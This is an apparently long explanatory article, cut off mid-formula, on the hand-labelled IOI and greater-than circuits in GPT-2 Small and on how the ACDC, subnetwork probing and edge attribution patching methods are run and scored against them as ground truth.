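# Hand-labelled GPT-2 Small circuits as ground truth for automated circuit discovery

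## What a circuit in GPT-2 Small is and why methods are scored against one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of its parts. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network that they claim carries out one task. In 2022 and 2023, two teams worked out circuits by hand for GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers have since written programs that search for circuits automatically, and they often test these programs by comparing the results with the two teams' circuits.

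The first hand-made circuit is for indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such sentences, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because it compares the right name with only one other name. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The second circuit, by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, is for the greater-than task. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model should put a two-digit number above 17. According to Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*, interpretability research before 2022 had mostly dealt with single features or neurons, so an account of a whole task from input to output was new.

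### The model as a graph

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP), for a total of 144 heads. The heads move information between token positions, and the MLPs transform the information at each position separately.

Each head has three inputs: queries, keys and values. How well the query at one position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones determines how strongly the head attends to each of them, and the values determine what information it moves. If the query at the final "to" matches the key at "Mary", the head moves information about "Mary" to the position where the model predicts the next word. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, starting from zero, so 10.0 is the first head in the eleventh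 layer.

The parts communicate through the residual stream, a vector of numbers at each token position. It starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Every head and every MLP takes the stream as input and adds its own output back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out what follows from this: at any depth, the stream is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier components have added. For layer 9 that gives

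x₉ = x₀ + (outputs of heads 0.0 to 8.11) + (outputs of MLPs 0 to 8),

which is a sum of 1 + 108 + 9 = 118 terms.

The graph view depends on this sum. Suppose head 2.2 adds something to the stream. Six layers lie between it and head 9.9, but its contribution is still one of the 118 terms when head 9.9 computes its query, and a researcher can single out that term and change it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as "virtual weights" that connect any pair of layers directly, however far apart they are. (The separation is slightly untidy, because the model rescales the whole sum before each component uses it.)

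The nodes of the graph are the model's components, with each head's query, key and value inputs kept separate. An edge is the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input, and it can join any component to any later one. Two heads in the same layer have no edge between them because they run in parallel.

Counting the starting vector as a node, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges: 31,320 lead into the queries, keys and values of the heads, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the final output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the same total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,923. The difference of 432 is exactly three per head, so it probably comes from how the edges are counted.

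Researchers have chosen different levels of detail. Wang and colleagues treated the same head at different token positions as separate nodes, while the graph with some 32,000 edges combines all positions. A more detailed graph could use single neurons as nodes.

Any selection of edges is a subgraph, so 32,491 edges give 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. A circuit is supposed to be the subgraph responsible for the task. The usual test is to disable all the other edges and see whether the model can still do the task.

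### Disabling a part of the model

Suppose someone suspects that head 9.9 helps to produce "Mary". Activation patching, the standard way to check, takes two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) puts it for non-specialists:

1. Run the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and record the scores for "Mary" and "John".
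3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the output of head 9.9 with the one saved from the first prompt. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

If Mary's lead over John shrinks in the third run, the answer depended on something that head 9.9 carried.

Wang and colleagues designed the Alice-Bob-Charlie sentence, which researchers call the ABC prompt, for this purpose. It has the same grammar as the IOI prompt, but it uses three unrelated names and repeats none of them, so it has no right answer. Patching from it therefore removes information about which names are in the IOI prompt and which one is repeated, but preserves information the two prompts share. For instance, both call for a person's name as the next word, so the components that determine this behave much the same on both, and the experiment does not detect them.

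An IOI circuit is always a circuit for the difference between two sets of prompts, so a different second prompt would have produced a different circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several alternatives for IOI. If the second prompt is "John and Mary … Mary", patching traces the identity and position of the indirect object, but a component that only registers the repetition of a name would not show up, because this prompt also repeats one. The ABC prompt changes all the names at once, and the paper recommends that kind of change for finding and confirming all the relevant components.

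Ablation means replacing an activation to remove its information. The replacement can come from another prompt, but it can also be zero or an average over many prompts. Zero ablation is easy, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones, which may be far from zero. To test their circuit, they instead used mean ablation, replacing the head's output with its average over many ABC prompts. They averaged only over prompts with the same sentence template, to preserve the grammatical role of each position. They used ABC prompts because an average over IOI prompts would still have contained the information that some name is repeated, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task.

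The third kind, resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its value from a run on another prompt, as in the three steps above. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, citing an argument that zeros and averages push the model into states that no real text would produce, whereas a resampled value is at least one that the component actually outputs.

The same ablations work on edges. To ablate the edge from head 2.2 to the query of head 9.9, we subtract head 2.2's contribution on the IOI prompt from the sum that goes into that query and add its contribution on the ABC prompt. Every other component still receives the original sum. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced and used to trace their circuit, extends this to chosen routes through the model. To run a circuit on its own, we ablate every edge outside it and look at the output.

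Patching can miss components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. If only one is ablated, the other still produces the answer, so both look useless when tested one at a time. GPT-2 Small has backup components of this kind for IOI, so the problem arises in practice. Patching in the opposite direction, from the IOI prompt into the ABC prompt, tests which component is enough to restore the right answer. This finds both A and B, but it fails where the model needs two components together, because restoring only one has no effect.

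### Two measures of the effect

Once a researcher has ablated something, the output has to yield a number. The most common one for IOI is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's. For example, with made-up scores:

- Full model: Mary 16.0, John 12.4. The logit difference is 3.6, which makes "Mary" about 37 times as probable as "John".
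- After an ablation: Mary 15.0, John 14.0. The difference is 1.0, and "Mary" is less than three times as probable.

GPT-2 Small's actual average on IOI is 3.56, as Wang and colleagues measured it.

The other measure, KL divergence, compares the whole output distribution. If P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and Q(t) the probability after ablation, it is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Treating all other words as one token, for simplicity:

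- Full model: Mary 0.50, John 0.10, anything else 0.40. After an ablation: Mary 0.25, John 0.05, anything else 0.70.
- KL divergence: 0.50 × ln 2 + 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.70) ≈ 0.19.

The logit difference in this second example stays at ln 5, or about 1.6, because "Mary" is five times as probable as "John" both before and after. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on what one wants to find. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, because it ignores components that raise or lower the logits of both names equally.

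For automated searches, Conmy and colleagues instead preferred KL divergence to logit difference. Some heads in GPT-2 Small make the right answer less likely, so a search that maximises logit difference will remove them and produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. In one run of an early version of their program, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0 as the subgraph shrank. KL divergence rules out this problem because it counts any departure from the full model's output as an error. The drawback is that it also counts departures that have nothing to do with the choice between John and Mary.

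The greater-than task has many right answers, so it is scored by the total probability of numbers above 17 minus the total probability of 17 and below. Its counterpart to the ABC prompt has a starting year that ends in 01, which rules out almost no completions.

### Why two hand-made circuits became the reference

To find a circuit by hand, researchers run repeated patching experiments, usually working backwards from the output, and decide after each one what to keep. Conmy and colleagues recognised that this step was mechanical enough to automate. Three automated methods matter most here. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), their own method, tests edges one by one from output to input and deletes those whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Subnetwork probing (SP), an older technique that they adapted, uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps few components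 while preserving the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Each of these methods returns a subgraph, and someone then has to judge whether it is the right one. GPT-2 Small's algorithm for IOI came from training, so there is no specification to check the subgraph against. One can measure whether the subgraph reproduces the model's output, but because the model has redundant components, two quite different subgraphs may both do that reasonably well. Researchers can also build small transformers from a known program, where the right circuit is certain, and Conmy and colleagues tested on two of them. But a method that works on these toy models may not work on a model that learned from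 ordinary text.

The circuits for IOI and greater-than were the obvious solution because they describe a real language model and researchers had already worked them out by hand. Conmy and colleagues treated the search as a classification problem, in which a good method returns the edges in the published circuit and leaves out the rest. Syed and colleagues also used these circuits "as a ground truth", meaning an answer key assumed to be correct. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested a successor to EAP against them too, although it mainly argues for judging circuits in another way. Both tasks were still used as test cases in 2026.

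Running the automated methods and counting the results shows how much of the two labelled circuits they recover and how much they return that is not in them. It is harder to say whether the labels deserve to be called ground truth. Conmy and colleagues, who set up the comparison, had doubts from the start, writing that the published circuits are "likely to have included extraneous edges and miss more important edges". If they are right, some of the edges counted as a method's mistakes are errors in the labels, and the score alone does not show which ones.

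## How the IOI and greater-than components were labelled by hand

Both teams worked backwards from the model's output. Each round of patching gave them a chart of effects, most of them close to zero, and they used it to choose which components to keep.

### The IOI sentences

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research wrote 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled the templates with 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and things, all one token long so that token positions line up across sentences. They also used versions of the templates with the first two names swapped.

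Five token positions matter. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" is S1 (S for subject), the word after it is S1+1, "Mary" is IO, the second "John" is S2 and the final "to" is END. A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the name that remains. The team wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

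The IOI circuit explains only how the model chooses between the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI, rather than 99.3%, presumably because the model there had to rank "Mary" above every other word, not just above "John".

### Working back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. If the answer gets worse, the head may have written to the output directly, or a later head may have used what it wrote. Path patching separates these cases. It takes a sender (one attention head) and a receiver, which is either an input of some later heads or the final state of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues ran the model four times for each pair:

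1. Run the ABC prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run the IOI prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the IOI prompt with the sender's output from the first run and every other head frozen at its output from the second. The MLPs recompute. Record what the receiver would get.
4. Run the IOI prompt again, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

The effect of that path is the change in logit difference between the second and fourth runs, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. This effect cannot pass through a third head, because the other heads stay frozen in step 3. It can pass through MLPs, which the method treats as part of the connections between heads.

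Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream at END as the receiver. Of the 144 heads, only a few in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average, so the team guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only there, and looked at which tokens had the highest logits. The name was among the top five in over 95% of 1,000 samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, and the same check with the sign reversed gave 98%. The team speculates that these Negative Name Mover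 Heads help keep the model from being very confident when it is wrong.

To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John, the team looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries. They left the keys and values alone, reasoning that the values only copy the name and that Mary's key probably contains little information about the task because her name appears so early in the sentence. They found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, that attend from END to the second "John". Patching these heads made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so the team called them S-Inhibition Heads.

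These heads could be passing on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. To find out, the team built sentences in which one kind of information was intact, random or reversed, and patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from those sentences into ordinary ones. The resulting logit differences were:

| | Position information intact | Position information reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name information intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
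| Name information random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name information reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The sum 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T fits these numbers with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. When both are reversed, the model scores "John" above "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" above "John".

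But the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", so earlier heads must have written the position of the first "John" there. Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values turned up four candidates. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team named them Duplicate Token Heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Papers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, had already described induction heads, which find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and predict that it will follow again. An induction head can do this only if another head has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. Patching into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 turned up two heads that do this, 2.2 and 4.11, which are called Previous Token Heads.

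Tests outside IOI support these names. On sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern. In IOI, however, the Induction Heads play an unusual role because their output gives later heads the position of the first "John". The team did not work out how it does this.

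Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affected the S-Inhibition Heads through their keys. These three spread their attention over more tokens, so the team called them "fuzzy" and added them to the existing classes.

Finally, the team removed all three Name Movers at once to check whether it had missed any heads that did the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had done little before, had started to copy the right name. The team added eight of these to the circuit and called them Backup Name Mover Heads.

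### The 26 heads in one sentence

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copies the subject's name to the next word |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attends to the earlier copy of the name and records its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Finds the same position through the word after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from the subject |
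| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attends to the remaining name and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attends to the same name and lowers its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Takes over when the Name Movers are gone |

In the John-and-Mary sentence, the circuit starts at the word "and", where heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that the word before it was "John". When the model reaches the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first one. The Induction Heads match the second "John" against the record at "and". Both groups now write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second, probably as a distance between the two. (The team found that sentences with longer openings left the result unchanged as long as the distance stayed the same.)

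At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads read this information from the second "John" and pass it to the queries of the Name Movers. This makes the Name Movers avoid "John" and attend to "Mary", instead of dividing their attention among the names. The Name Movers then raise the logit of "Mary", and the Negative Name Movers partly reverse this increase.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then set three criteria that a circuit should meet. F(C) is the average logit difference when a circuit C runs alone, with every head outside it replaced by that head's mean over ABC prompts. F(M) is the same average for the full model M, which is 3.56. C \ K is the circuit C without the heads in a set K.

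**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, using |F(M) − F(C)|, where smaller is better. F was 3.56 for the model and 3.10 for the circuit, a gap of 0.46, or 13%. The often-quoted 87% is the share of the model's score that the circuit recovers.

A faithful circuit can still leave out redundant parts. The team compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness score was 0.1, which the team called comparable. If that score is on the same scale as the larger circuit's 0.46, the smaller circuit is closer to the model. Either way, the team had no reason to prefer the larger circuit based on faithfulness.

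**Completeness** is meant to detect parts missing from the circuit. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small. That is, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should make both worse by about the same amount. If the model does much better, it must have a backup component that the circuit lacks. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so the team could only test a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the differences were small for the full circuit and clearly larger for the 13-head circuit.

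The team also searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time to maximize the score. This produced scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. One set the search found, consisting of heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7, mixes three classes, and the team could not say what it revealed. On this test the full circuit was about as incomplete as the simple one.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. The definition includes K because some heads are redundant, and a backup head has an effect only once the heads it stands in for are removed. For Duplicate Token Head 3.0, K contains the other two heads in its class. The logit difference is 1.05 without those two and 0.60 without all three, so head 3.0 accounts for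 0.45, or 13% of the model's performance. Every head in the circuit accounted for at least 1%, but 9.0 and 11.9 barely did, changing the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

This test is easy to pass, because the researchers may choose K separately for each head, and for several heads they had to choose it with care. Using the absolute value makes it even easier. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing Name Mover 9.6 as well increases the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts in favour of keeping it. The first entry in the team's list of these results has an empty K, so its starting value should be the whole circuit's logit difference of 3.10, but it is 2.62. That would be 74% of the model's performance instead of 87%. The figures may come from different runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

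As a more practical check, the team used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%. These results support the general account of duplicate detection, but they are weaker evidence about the individual heads. The team also conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

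### Where judgement entered

For most of the classes, Wang and colleagues kept the heads whose effects looked large on the chart, without giving a numerical cut-off. For the backup heads, however, they "arbitrarily chose" the eight that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. Those eight are almost a third of the labelled heads, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the list noticeably. The team says the exact choice hardly affects how the circuit behaves. That is reassuring for their explanation of the circuit, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the list to mark a head as right or wrong.

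On an ordinary IOI sentence the backup heads contribute little, and they matter only after someone has removed the Name Movers. Whether they belong in the circuit depends on whether a circuit includes components the model could fall back on, as well as those it normally uses. Only four of the eight behave like Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers the model's score for that name. The team guessed that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

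The team chose to leave the MLPs out of the circuit. When it ablated them one at a time, only the first, MLP 0, had a large effect. Without it, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit. But removing all the later MLPs together is just as damaging and lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so IOI depends on them too. The team left the MLPs' role to future work and kept them in place in all its tests of the circuit. The 87% therefore measures the performance of 26 heads with all 12 MLPs intact.

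Each label also specifies a token position. Head 2.2, for example, is in the circuit only at S1+1, and the test ablates it at every other token. The circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs and 18% of the model's heads.

The number of heads in the IOI circuit differs between versions of the work. Wang and colleagues' abstracts for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop and for ICLR 2023, where the work was published, both give 28 heads in seven classes. The version of the paper that most researchers use has 26, and neither it nor the abstracts identify the two missing heads. A reference note in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which shares an author with the IOI paper, says that path patching appeared only in the later, freely posted version of the IOI paper. The abstracts with 28 heads mention "causal interventions and projections" but not path patching.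 Most likely, the team re-examined the circuit with the new method and dropped two heads, though this is only an inference.

### What the IOI team said about its own result

The paper reports that the team could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. The team also lacked time for some of the checks it wanted to run on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, such as confirming from the weights that the Duplicate Token Heads copy position information. A first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium suggested that its heads behave in more complicated ways, although *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the IOI circuit in that model.

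The IOI team chose the task because it has clear steps, and they warned that most of what a language model does is probably harder to interpret. The logit difference varied between sentences by about 40% of its average. They had no good explanation for this, but suspected that each template uses a slightly different circuit and that the one they found was the most active across all templates.

Variengien, a co-author, later tested the circuit more strictly by replacing everything outside the claimed paths with values from other prompts. The logit difference was about half the full model's, down from 87% in the original test, even with all the MLPs left in. He attributed the drop partly to values from other prompts doing more damage than averages, and partly to the original test checking only which heads were present, not which paths the information took. In that test, for instance, a Name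 Mover could still receive the Induction Heads' output directly, although the circuit has no such connection. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to overturn the paper's claims.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues used a single template, "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year within it. They filled it with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". Centuries ranged from 11 to 17 and start years from 02 to 98. The limits on years came from GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but treats 1700 as one token. This means "00" would never naturally follow "17", so the model could not fairly be expected to predict it.

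Their main measure, the probability difference, is the total probability of years above YY minus the total probability of YY and the years below it. If the start year is 41 and the model puts 85% of its probability on 42 to 99 and 5% on 00 to 41, the score is 80%. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would do very well on this measure, so the team added a second one, the probability of YY+1 minus that of YY−1, which is positive only if the probability rises around the start year. GPT-2 Small averaged 6.0% on this second measure.

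The patching prompts use a start year ending in 01 but keep the same century and noun, so patching isolates the information about YY, the last two digits of the start year. If the original sentence has a start year ending in 41, a component that normally raises the probability of end years after 41 will then raise the probability of those after 01. The years from 02 to 41 are wrong answers for the original sentence.

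The search again began at the output, this time with MLPs as well as heads among the candidates. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest direct effects, along with head 9.1. MLPs cannot take information from earlier tokens, so some heads had to bring them the start year. The team traced the inputs of each MLP in turn. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relied on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. That makes seven heads and four MLPs. (Two figure captions refer to heads 7.11 and 8.10, probably because someone swapped the digits of 7.10 and 8.11.)

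All seven heads have roughly the same job. They attend from the end of the sentence to YY and write that number into the residual stream. The MLPs do the comparison. Hanna and colleagues translated each component's output into scores for the possible years, and the heads mainly raised YY itself, while MLPs 9 and 10 raised the years above it. MLP 11 raised roughly the first 50 years after YY, which would keep the war from lasting too long. MLP 8 showed no such pattern. To see what it was for, the team patched its direct connection to the output and its connections through later MLPs separately:

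| | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching the paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 thus mainly passes information to the later MLPs, while MLP 10 mainly writes directly to the output. MLP 11 is last, so it can only write to the output.

To test the circuit, the team gave the model the real sentence only along the circuit's paths and the 01 sentence everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, so the circuit accounts for most of the full model's 81.7%. They report the share as 89.5%, though dividing the two figures gives 89.0%. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit received the 01 sentence, the score fell to −36.6%, which shows that the model needs these components.

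This version of the circuit starts at the seven heads and does not explain where their inputs come from. In an appendix, the team extends it back to the tokens by adding heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and MLPs 0 to 3, making ten heads and eight MLPs in total. The extended circuit scored 71.5%, almost the same as the first version, but the team did not trace the heads' queries, which still received the real sentence in full. Anyone who uses "the greater-than circuit" as a reference therefore has to choose between the two versions.

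How the MLPs compare numbers is still unclear. No single one of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons computes greater-than, though the ten most important roughly do so together. The model represents the start years in numerical order, but removing the dimensions that hold this order made little difference. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and real arithmetic. GPT-2 Small also uses the same circuit when it should not. Given a war that *ended* in 17YY and started in 17, it predicts a start date after the end.

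### Heads with roles and MLPs that compute

The IOI labels describe how information moves. Every head has a function and a position, and most of the functions concern which token to attend to. In the greater-than circuit, the heads only deliver the input to a calculation, and the labels describe where that calculation happens. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses greater-than as a test case because its circuit relies so heavily on MLPs.

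This contrast comes partly from the tasks, since finding a repeated name means comparing tokens in different places, which only attention can do, and partly from the method. In the IOI version of path patching, an effect that passes from one head through an MLP to another head counts as a connection between the two heads. In the greater-than version, the MLP is a component with its own connections. If the IOI team had done the same, its circuit would almost certainly have contained MLP 0 and perhaps several other MLPs.

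The two lists also share heads 5.5 and 6.9, which are Induction Heads in the IOI circuit and carry the start year in the greater-than circuit. These are probably the same behaviour. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the earlier "17" is followed by "32", which is the token an induction head would attend to from the final "17". The extended greater-than circuit shares a third head with IOI, the Duplicate Token Head 0.1.

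Components are missing from the two circuits for different reasons. The greater-than team left out MLP 5 because they measured its effect and found it too small, whereas the IOI team considered only heads for inclusion. If an automated method returns MLP 5, its result therefore contradicts a measurement in the greater-than task, but in IOI it differs only from the team's choice of what to study.

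## How ACDC, subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching produce a circuit

An automated method decides which patching effects are large by using a rule and a number that the user sets in advance, rather than the researchers' judgement. The user still has to choose the task, the prompts, the corrupted prompts (ABC sentences for IOI, 01 sentences for greater-than), the metric and the level of detail of the graph. Conmy and colleagues ran their IOI experiments on 50 prompts from a single template and their greater-than experiments on 100 prompts.

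Each corrupted prompt must align with its original token by token, because the methods swap activations position by position. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists this requirement for EAP and its later variants. ACDC and subnetwork probing also have this requirement, unless the user ablates with zeros.

### ACDC

ACDC starts from the graph of the full model, G, and tries to delete the edges one at a time. H is the graph that remains at any point. ACDC runs H by resample-ablating every deleted edge with values saved from one run on the corrupted prompt. D(H) is the KL divergence between the outputs of G and H, averaged over the prompts.

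1. Start with H = G, so that D(H) = 0.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input (reverse topological order) and begin with the output.
3. Take an edge that leads into the current node, remove it for the moment and compute D again.
4. If D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. After testing every edge into this node, go on to the next node, and stop after the last one.

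Working backwards from the output saves effort, as it did for the researchers who traced circuits by hand. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that flows into it can reach the output, so ACDC can remove its incoming edges without testing them.

The threshold τ determines how large the circuit will be. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next variable name in a Python function's description. Of the model's 1,377 edges, ACDC kept 34 at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The algorithm provides no way to determine which circuit is right, so researchers usually run it at many thresholds.

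### A run on five edges

A made-up model has an input, a head A, a later head B and an output with two possible answers. The input is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Head A passes on what it receives. Head B outputs 2 times what it gets from A plus 0.1 times what it gets from the input. The logit difference is B's output plus 0.2 times A's output. On the original prompt, the logit difference is 2.1 + 0.2 = 2.3, which gives the right answer a probability of about 91%. On the corrupted prompt it is 0, which gives each answer a probability of 50%.

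With τ = 0.01, ACDC goes through the edges like this:

| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | KL divergence | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.2 | 0.3112 | 0.3112 | Keep |
| A → output | 2.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | Delete |
| A → B | 0.1 | 0.3484 | 0.3466 | Keep |
| input → B | 2.0 | 0.0040 | 0.0023 | Delete |
| input → A | 0.0 | 0.3880 | 0.3840 | Keep |

The result is the chain input → A → B → output, which is what a person would probably have drawn.

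If τ is lowered to 0.002, ACDC still deletes A → output, which raises the KL divergence by 0.0017, but it keeps input → B, because deleting that edge as well would add another 0.0023. Input → B is the weaker edge, adding 0.1 to the logit difference while A → output adds 0.2. ACDC keeps it only because it tests it second; deleting it first would have raised the KL divergence by only 0.0004. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the lost logit difference, so each further loss raises it by more than the last.

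The order in which ACDC tests edges affects the result, and the user chooses part of that order. For example, the order determines which of two redundant components ACDC keeps. ACDC must visit nodes from output to input, but it can test the edges into each node in any order. By default, Conmy and colleagues went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower. On one task, predicting repeated text with a two-layer model, they got better results by reversing the order of the heads, but they don't explain why.

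Small losses can also add up, because ACDC compares each deletion with the current subgraph, not the full model. On the docstring task, the final KL divergence was 0.33 at τ = 0.005, or 66 times the threshold. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, instead describes ACDC as removing an edge if the metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value. That is a different algorithm, which would cap the total loss. In the five-edge example with a threshold of 0.003, the original rule deletes both weak edges, while the toolkit's version keeps input → B because deleting it would bring the total loss to 0.0040.

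Users can also replace KL divergence with a task metric such as logit difference. If F is the metric with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, ACDC deletes an edge when F(H without the edge) − F(H) < τ. The ACDC paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because it would delete exactly the edges that matter. To stop ACDC from deleting every edge that works against the right answer, Conmy and colleagues also tried deleting only edges that changed the score little in either direction, but on IOI this did even worse than plain logit difference.

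### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing (SP) to test whether the language model BERT had learned linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Researchers usually test this by training a small neural network, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. SP instead looks for a part of BERT that can already do most of the task. It sets some of BERT's weights to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds a simple classifier on top.

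On dependency parsing, the task of working out which words in a sentence depend on which others, the subnetwork scored 86.9 and an ordinary probe scored 76.7. When the researchers reset all of BERT's weights, leaving nothing to find, the subnetwork's score fell to 39.8 and the probe's to 42.8.

Keeping or dropping a weight is a yes-or-no choice, and gradient descent needs something it can change gradually. Cao and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a mask Z between 0 and 1. The mask is random, and a learned number θ makes it lean towards 0 or 1. At each training step:

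1. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Compute S = σ((ln(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply S tends towards the extremes.
3. Stretch and clip the result: Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1)).

Clipping makes Z exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. A mask can therefore be fully off or fully on, while values in between still provide a gradient.

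Training minimises the average loss on the task plus λ × R. The penalty R is the average probability that a mask is not zero, which for d masks works out as

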